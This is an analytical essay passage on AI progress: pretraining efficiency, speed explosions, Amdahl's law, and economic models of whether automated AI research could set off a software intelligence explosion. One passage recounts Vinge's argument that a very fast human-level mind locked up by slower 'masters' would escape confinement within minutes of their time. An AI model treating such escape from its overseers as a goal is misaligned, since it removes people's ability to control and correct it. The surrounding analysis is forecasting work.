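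Some of that saving is an accounting effect. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much computing to train. But BERT had to be trained first, and estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out that computing.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. They used up to 10^19 FLOP per model and tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together increased efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains.

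The two experiments measured different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Gundlach's. Gundlach's team trained and tested its models on the same kind of web text. Better-chosen data would not necessarily help a model predict the worse pages that its developers had thrown out. Patel and Han compared only transformers, so their comparison left out the largest change in Gundlach's list, the switch to transformers.

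The gain from careful filtering may shrink in larger models, which have room to store almost anything they are trained on, while a small network has room for only some of it. Filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same text many times. Patel and Han think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. As networks grow, the corrections to their parameters can become uselessly large or small, and the chips can run out of memory. A design that prevents these problems may save no computing in a small model that would have trained successfully without it.

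### The jump in 2026

Outsiders had little data on the largest models until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It reports the losses, or prediction errors, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a portion of the company's own code that had been kept out of training. A base model has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but has not had the further training that turns it into a product.

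GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began solving important open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of code probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the earlier example, the first lowered it by 0.21 and the second by 0.16.

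A scaling law also shows how much faster effective compute would have had to grow. If it grows g-fold a year, then at any moment

yearly fall in loss = a × excess loss × ln g

The excess loss was no larger after the break than before it. If a also stayed the same, ln g must have risen at least 7.1-fold, so effective compute had to grow by at least g^7.1 a year, where g is the annual growth factor before the break. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year before the break, it would then have needed to grow 20-million-fold a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have needed to grow about 18-fold, which is quite possible. We can therefore infer little about better methods from the size of the acceleration without knowing how slowly pretraining had been advancing before 2026.

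Pretraining had apparently been advancing very slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, this was because another hundredfold increase in computing for pretraining would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and because the company had found cheaper ways to improve its products. GPT-5 used less computing for pretraining than the model before it.

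In *gw's Shortform*, on the internet forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that most of the jump came from OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, then applying two years of ordinary research all at once and using its spare computing for a series of larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way, and the date fits the break in METR's graph. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

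The measurement could also be misleading. A model that trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better even if it had not improved at anything else. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artifact. A change in how OpenAI splits text into pieces, which affects the loss, can't explain a break in 2026, because OpenAI made that change with GPT-4o in 2024.

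I find gw's explanation the most convincing because it accounts for the slow years as well as the fast one. If it is right, the record is evidence of faster progress but not of a lasting sevenfold increase in the rate. We also can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from methods, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing went into each model.

OpenAI's products improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the loss hardly moved. Most of that improvement came from further training after pretraining and from letting models reason at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI's essay, early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with ten times more compute. But they also use far more computing for each answer, so this gain still came partly from more computing.

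### Why the shares do not add up

Forecasters usually assume that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this formula is wrong because the benefit of some methods depends on the scale of computing. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing to use them. In that case, whichever of the two is smaller limits capability, and progress cannot be divided into a percentage from each.

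The evidence suggests something less extreme, but the shares are still ambiguous. By the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer is worth a factor of about 15 at 10^16 FLOP and about 3,200 at 10^22. Suppose researchers make that change and also increase computing a millionfold, from the lower figure to the higher. An LSTM would need about 3.2 billion times its original computing to match the result. The credit depends on which change one counts first:

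| Counted first | Factor from better methods | Factor from more computing | Methods' share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 15 | 210 million | 12% |
| More computing | 3,200 | 1 million | 37% |

Neither order is more correct. In their second calculation, Ho and colleagues averaged over the possible orders, which is a fair way to get a single number but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

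The same curves suggest that matching a notable model of 2023 without the new methods would have taken about 3,400 times as much computing. Training compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so developers would have needed nearly six more years of growth, if they could have afforded it. The new methods would have achieved much less on old computers. If the curves for the transformer and the LSTM are extended to smaller amounts of computing, they cross near 10^13 FLOP, and below that the LSTM does better. A computer running at 1 MIPS, like those most AI programs had before 1990, would take about four months to do that much work. The crossing point is very uncertain, but a researcher in the 1980s who thought of the transformer might well have tested it and given up.

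That supports Moravec's belief that faster computers lead to better software, and gives a reason he didn't have, which is that hardware lets people discover which methods are good as well as run them. But somebody still has to propose the methods, and more computing would not have turned an LSTM into a transformer.

Forecasts that multiply a hardware trend by an algorithmic trend may therefore count some of the same growth twice. The 63% yearly gain over LSTMs depends on training compute growing about fourfold a year. If budgets stayed flat, training compute would grow only as fast as AI chips become cheaper, about 49% a year, and the measured gain from the same methods would drop to about 15% a year.

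## Whether a faster mind would be enough

A machine that could do everything people can do would not necessarily cause a singularity, since the world already has eight billion people. The most obvious way to get more out of such a machine is to run it on faster computers. Whether the added speed would be enough to cause a singularity is a separate question from when the machine will arrive.

Vinge used the "weakly superhuman" machine, a human-level mind run very fast, to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely confined. Suppose your masters lock you in your house with a limited data connection, and they think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that you would escape within a few years of your time, or a couple of minutes of theirs.

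Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster mind, though Vinge found it hard to say exactly what. If the dog's mind in his example ran a million times faster, it would go through a thousand years of dog life in about nine hours, but it would presumably still not understand fractions.

That argument is convincing about dogs, but a person can write down an idea, find the mistake in it next week, and build a machine that does the job better. A fast human-level mind, unlike a fast dog, could therefore work on designing a better kind of mind.

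The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs that can be divided among them. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Each is better at some tasks than the others, but Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually create the other two. If so, speed might be enough to start with, even if the singularity itself needs minds of a different kind.

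### The speed explosion

Bostrom's illustrations of speed are striking. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his estimate that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. To the slower of the two, a falling teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet. (A drop from table height would actually seem to last a little over an hour.)

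Real machines may not get so far ahead. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* bases its estimate of a millionfold speed-up on the assumption that a brain-like chip running at billions of cycles a second could compute a thought in about a thousand cycles. The estimate depends on how much thinking counts as one thought.

A more ambitious argument is that fast minds would design faster computers, which would make them faster still. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, set it out in 1985. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve twice as fast if machines doubled the size of the computer science community. He used two equations:

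dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c, where A = (ln 2) ÷ 4 = 0.173

Here c is the size of the community, counting both people and machines, and it starts at 1. The amount of computing a dollar buys, x, also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on new machine researchers. The first equation makes the community grow as fast as the money can buy machines. The second makes prices fall faster as the community grows. Together they give

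dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1) ÷ 2

Because growth depends on the square of c, it is faster than exponential, and c reaches infinity at a definite date. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, that date is about 11 years away. Nearly all the growth comes at the end. The community is only about ten times its original size a little over a year before that date, and about a hundred times its original size six weeks before it.

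Solomonoff thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in those 11 years. He didn't expect an infinity, which in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. By his price estimates, the 11 years could have begun in 2025 if the software had been ready.

Yudkowsky gave a shorter version on the Extropians email list. Computing speed doubles every two years, or more precisely every two years of the researchers' work. Once the researchers run on the computers they are designing, the first doubling gives them two years of work in one calendar year, the next gives them two years of work in six months, and so on:

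2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The sum is finite because each doubling takes half the time remaining before the end of year four. The first ten doublings, which make the machines 1,024 times as fast, take 3.996 years. All later doublings fit into the last day and a half.

Hanson had objected that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that nobody needed to be smarter to keep ahead of a task, however fast its difficulty grew, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Another subscriber answered the first point by saying that the machines in this scenario already have human intelligence, so only their speed has to improve.

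Hanson's second point is harder to answer. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much thinking as the one before. The machines are also twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the last, and if k is less than 2 the total is

2 ÷ (1 − k/2) years

With k at 1.5, the infinity comes after eight years instead of four. With k at 2, every doubling takes two years, as it did when people did the work, and with k above 2, progress slows down. So the rate at which the difficulty grows matters, and Yudkowsky was wrong to say otherwise. He made the same argument that year in an essay that predicted a singularity by 2021, and later marked the essay obsolete.

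In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treated a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, and did not count extra speed as extra intelligence. The two work well together, however. If each machine needs two years of its own time to build another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every limit within four years. After ten rounds, the machines would be about a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thought it unlikely that human brains are near the physical limits.

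### The view from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, imagined a society of software minds, perhaps copied from human brains. They live in a virtual world on computers that keep getting faster, and Hutter asked who would notice the speedup.

If the extra computing speeds up the minds and their virtual world equally, the inhabitants can't tell that anything has changed, because their clocks speed up along with their thoughts. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down, and the people in it seem slower but no less intelligent. People outside see the opposite. For a while they can record the virtual world and play it back in slow motion, falling further behind as they watch. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up, and Hutter thought the activity might look like random noise,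 as perfectly compressed data does. Neither group has seen an intelligence explosion, because the inhabitants have experienced ordinary lives and the observers can't follow what is going on.

The result is different if the minds speed up but their surroundings don't. Each mind then has longer to think about what it observes, and Hutter expected this to improve its decisions. The improvement may have a limit, because one can only conclude so much from a given amount of information. In a simple enough world it certainly does. For example, someone who already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly wouldn't play any better with a faster brain. Extra computing could also be used to add more minds. This wouldn't make any of them more intelligent, but a larger society might produce more inventions each year.

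Hutter's distinction is sound, but a speed explosion could change history even if nobody perceived an intelligence explosion. If a virtual society did a thousand years of mathematics in a day, mathematicians outside would have a thousand years of results to read, even if those years had seemed uneventful to the society's members. It could not do the same for medicine, because patients outside would recover no faster than before.

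### Experiments and factories at ordinary speed

Engineers have a rule for calculating what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The share of the original time that can be speeded up is p, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If thinking takes 90% of the time in a research project and a machine thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, research speeds up by

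1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0009) = 9.9 times

If experiments and manufacturing take up a tenth of research time, a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human speeds up research 9.9 times, and one that thinks a million times faster speeds it up only 10.0 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress into years or months. A 9.9-fold speed-up would compress twenty years into two. Minds that think 1,000 times faster could compress those twenty years into three months only if thinking took up nearly 99% of research time.

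The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's series. If part of each two-year doubling is time spent making and testing chips, that part doesn't shrink:

| Share of each doubling that stays at ordinary speed | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time eventually approaches |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 years | zero |
| 10% | 5.6 years | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 12.0 years | 1 year |
| all of it | 20 years | 2 years |

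With any fixed delay, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. But a delay of 10% postpones the first thousandfold improvement by less than two years, and computers still become 32 times faster every year. The speed explosion therefore depends much more on how long manufacturing takes than on whether the series has a finite sum. If each step has to wait two years for a new data center, there is almost no explosion. This is one reason recent models of an intelligence explosion concentrate on software.

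Amdahl's law also assumes that a fast researcher would do the same experiments as a slow one. Someone with a thousand hours to think for every hour in the laboratory would probably plan better, and might replace some experiments with calculation. If that halved the time spent on experiments, the speed-up in the first example would be 19.6 times instead of 9.9.

On the other hand, experiments may get harder as the easy ones run out. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. For the first paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, researchers attached a few wires to a piece of graphene. Within several years, a publishable experiment might require stacking two sheets with an insulator between them, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the base under the stack. Faster thinking would do little to shorten such work.

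### Mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking

Fast minds should do best in mathematics, because mathematicians rarely need to wait for an experiment. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and a resolution of the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Many of the proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

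Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful service. If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent about 12,000 hours on all 4,000 problems, roughly what one person works in six years. Mathematicians had certainly spent longer than that on these problems, so the model did not succeed just by working longer. Either it did far more thinking per hour than a person does, or its thinking was better, and OpenAI's figures don't show which.

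The work was also cheap. In August, an earlier OpenAI model had solved ten open problems for about $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. At that price, a company can afford to try thousands of problems and publish the successes, as long as checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

But the model made publishable progress on only about 9% of the problems. With more time it might well have solved some of the others, though Hutter notes that many AI methods stop improving at some point, however much computing power they get. So even for work that is almost entirely thinking, these results don't establish that a fast enough mind will eventually solve everything.

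### Choosing experiments well

In sciences that do need experiments, a mind can also gain time by choosing better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate AI system, the same in every trial, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

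The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to do equally well (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the earlier example, a 2.3-fold reduction in the computing needed for experiments would raise the overall speed-up from 9.9 to about 22 times. For the leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months.

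One of the experiments comes close to testing speed alone. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for results, as a faster mind could. It wrote down predictions and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Opus 5.5 did about as well without the extra thinking, at a lower total cost, so better judgment can apparently replace a good deal of it.

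The researchers also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. The models were clearly weak at judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

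Every TasteVal task came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, so TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. Anthropic built a test that comes closer to measuring this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, picked the preferred answer 60% of the time with the most thinking time and 48% with little, compared with 50% for guessing.

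## Whether software could keep improving itself on fixed hardware

An intelligence explosion that didn't depend on new chips would require a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI while the amount of hardware stays roughly fixed. If such a loop can accelerate, hardware might determine when human-level AI arrives but have little effect on what follows.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that software could keep improving itself on fixed hardware. Improving software gets harder as the easy gains run out, but they concluded from past progress that once AI did all the research, better AI could speed up the work enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

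Chan, Winter and colleagues reached much the same view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, but also Davidson and Eth, so the two papers aren't independent. The group thinks AI does not yet speed up research enough to set off an explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

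### The growth equation

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Call the quality of the software A and the amount of research effort L. Software then improves at a rate of

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × L^λ

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves each year:

growth rate = c × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they partly duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly software gets harder to improve as it gets better. If β is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice as much effort to improve by another 1%.

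While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it. If a new version does the same work with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so L rises in proportion to A:

L = k × A

growth rate = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises as software improves, provided that λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β.

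r is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of the research input that produced it. When r is 1.4, doubling the research effort eventually makes software 2.6 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many AI researchers. When r is 0.7, the same doubling makes software only 1.6 times as efficient, and the additional copies are too few to offset the rising difficulty. Hanson had objected to Yudkowsky that each improvement might be much harder than the last, and r measures how quickly that difficulty rises.

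The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which gives

10^13 ÷ (5×10^5) = 2×10^7 researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Even the low figure, two million, is far more than the thousands of researchers a leading company employs. They assume that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current systems, and they count all of OpenAI's capacity, leaving none for customers.

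### One case above 1 and two that are not

In their main example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

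The other columns of the table use invented values for comparison. For r = 0.7, λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

| Improvement in software | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 32-fold | 14 months | 22.5 months | 36 months |
| 1,000-fold | 18 months | 45 months | 11 years |
| Pace of progress by then | 15 times as fast | unchanged | one-eighth as fast |

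Software keeps improving in all three cases. In the first, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months, which means the model no longer applies, as with Solomonoff's equations. Software can't improve forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. For a tenfold acceleration, r has to stay near 1.4 while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to the limit as a separate assumption in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They also include an initial jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace without that jump, so their example may be too slow.

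The model's value for λ is unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally expect progress to double at most, which corresponds to a λ of 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, and if λ is 0.5 it takes about 44. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates at all, but the model's dates can also vary a lot with λ.

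### How well anyone knows r

The values in that example are averages from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Epoch AI published. They estimated r for three areas of AI research, and their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warned that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realize.

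Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency over some past period by the growth rate of research input. Neither is easy to measure. Ho and Whitfill represented research input by the number of people who had published papers in a field. This count leaves out anyone in a neighboring field whose ideas proved useful, and it weights every author equally.

The top half of the fraction is no better. Epoch AI's 80% range for the yearly gain in efficiency runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and since growth rates are logarithms, the uncertainty in r is

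ln 50 ÷ ln 2 = 5.6

Even with a perfect count of researchers, the highest plausible r would be 5.6 times the lowest. Epoch AI considers some of the earlier analyses overly conservative, but the range is so wide that the true value could be above or below 1.

Existing estimates of r also measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of copies a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs a finished system. Better training gives the company a more capable system instead of more copies, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one can replace. Chan and colleagues point out that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, in which case the estimates are too low. The estimates also leave out most of the improvement that developers make after pretraining. However, economists have tested this kind of equation only on fields that grow by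 a few percent a year, so it may not describe a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software feedback loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes computing power. On fixed hardware, millions of AI researchers would share the chips that a few thousand people had used before, so they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

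How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to get the same research done as cheaply as possible will use σ% more computing per researcher. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu combined computing for research (K) with researchers (L) in a standard formula:

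research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much computing counts. Suppose γ is one half, K stays at 1, and L rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 2, research effort increases 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers could make it more than double.

With substitutes, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. With complements, computing caps research effort, so progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible, because people could then have set off an explosion without AI.

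Researchers collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year, 27 in all. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the amount of computing used. They then looked at how the ratio of computing to employees changed as chips became cheaper relative to people.

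In the first version of the analysis, K is simply the amount of computing available for research, and σ comes out at 2.58, so researchers and computing are good substitutes. The second version allows for the growth of the largest models. A test that told researchers something useful about GPT-2 might be far too small to tell them anything about GPT-4. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model:

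number of experiments = x × computing for research ÷ computing for training

When x allows for learning from smaller tests, the estimated σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

The answers are opposite because, relative to wages, computing became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so much more computing that wages became a smaller share of their spending, as one would expect if computing can replace labor. But the largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper, which raised the price of experiments on that scale. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if they couldn't do without them.

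Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that its result could be badly wrong. The first version is also weak, because its σ falls to 1.49 when they use only the data since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. A σ of 0.89 would make researchers and computing complements.

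More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let a company train a better model with the same chips, so a test on the scale of its best model still uses the same share of its hardware. To ease the bottleneck, researchers would have to learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, they can run a thousand times as many. A one-time gain would raise the limit on progress only once, but AI researchers who kept getting better at learning from small tests would keep raising it. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small models already works for some purposes. The leading models have also improved rapidly at choosing experiments in TasteVal, which is encouraging for the same reason, though each of those experiments used a single chip.

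Volunteers who competed to train a small language model made large gains on one fixed machine. But they could test every idea at full size in minutes, so their success is weak evidence about research on models that take months to train.

Training time is another obstacle, and adding researchers does little to shorten it. The longest training runs now last three months or more. In the example with r at 1.4, the third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about sixteen days. Developers could keep improving one model after pretraining, or use their better methods to reach the same level with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either would help. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This may affect AI research less than most fields, since a system can generate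 its own attempts and test which work.

### Gains that came from growing hardware

Even the estimates of r above 1 may be too high, because they come from years when hardware was growing quickly. Many of the most valuable methods are scale-dependent, and on fixed hardware they would lose the part of their gain that came from training larger models. The commentary *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* took the research by Gundlach and colleagues as a strong sign that a software-only explosion is unlikely, or would at least be slow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious. It treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress, and says it could count for or against an explosion depending on the rest of the model.

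In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agreed in November that the objection is correct but argued that the effect is probably small. He made up all the numbers in his examples, and the next few paragraphs use them only to show how the bias works.

Suppose that "mixture of experts", a design in which a network uses only some of its parameters for each word, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If researchers measure the gain only after training runs have reached 10^25 FLOP, they will credit the design with a factor of 4. In a software feedback loop on fixed hardware, computing power would not have grown, so the gain would have stayed much smaller.

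Davidson thinks AI companies measure progress over much shorter periods. In his example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10^25. It calculates that the methods of 2025 would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model:

10^26 ÷ (3×10^25) = 3.3

To see what would have happened on fixed hardware, the company should train a model using the methods of 2026 but only 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the older methods would need 2.5×10^25 to match that smaller model:

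2.5×10^25 ÷ 10^25 = 2.5

Most of the gain remains. If the company makes this comparison every three months instead of every year, its training runs grow by only about a third between comparisons, so the result is less prone to error.

But a small correction can matter a great deal when r is close to 1. Since r depends on growth rates, the change from 3.3 to 2.5 multiplies it by the ratio of their logarithms, 0.76. An r of 1.4 would become just under 1.1, and an r of 1.2 would become 0.9. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on his guess that companies measure often. The published estimates of r come from public records that cover years of rapid hardware growth, not from companies' frequent internal measurements, so the right correction for them could be larger than the one in his example.

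### The rising price of progress

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the feedback is much too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated from current data that it would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and accepts that AI is already superhuman in areas such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer.

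Some of his evidence concerns how little research AI does unaided. According to OpenAI's internal records for the first seven months of 2026, its models completed without human help 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. The longest tasks they could do with 80% reliability would take a person about fifteen minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, a leading model could do tasks of about three hours with the same reliability. Real research is evidently much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though the two sets of tasks are different.

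This is good evidence that people were still essential in July, but we can't infer much from it about r, which describes what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. AI's role is also changing quickly. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam reviewed experiments in which many AI agents worked on the same problem. Extra agents often solved it faster, but they did little to help a group solve harder problems, and sometimes adding more seemed to bring no further benefit. If research works the same way, λ is very low for additional copies of the same system, and a company that could run twenty million of them would gain much less than Chan and colleagues' estimate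 suggests. The loop would then depend on each generation being better at research than the last, which these experiments didn't test.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at cost instead. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found in November that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They also fitted a model of self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Naam had seen no acceleration two months before November, while the evaluator METR now attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI.

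Software might keep improving itself on fixed hardware even if each improvement takes more research than the last. When r is 1.4, each doubling of software requires about 1.65 times as much research effort as the previous one to keep the same pace. Hiring people to do that research would become steeply more expensive, but AI researchers could keep up because each doubling of software also doubles their number. Garicano and Imas's result makes a high r harder to believe, but r depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, and it can be above 1 even when they get harder quite quickly.

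Spending figures also combine the cost of researchers and chips. A software feedback loop increases only the research effort, so the relevant r is lower than one calculated from growth in total spending. If most past progress came from buying more chips, software would improve much more slowly on a fixed number of chips, no matter how many AI researchers were working on it.

### What companies could measure

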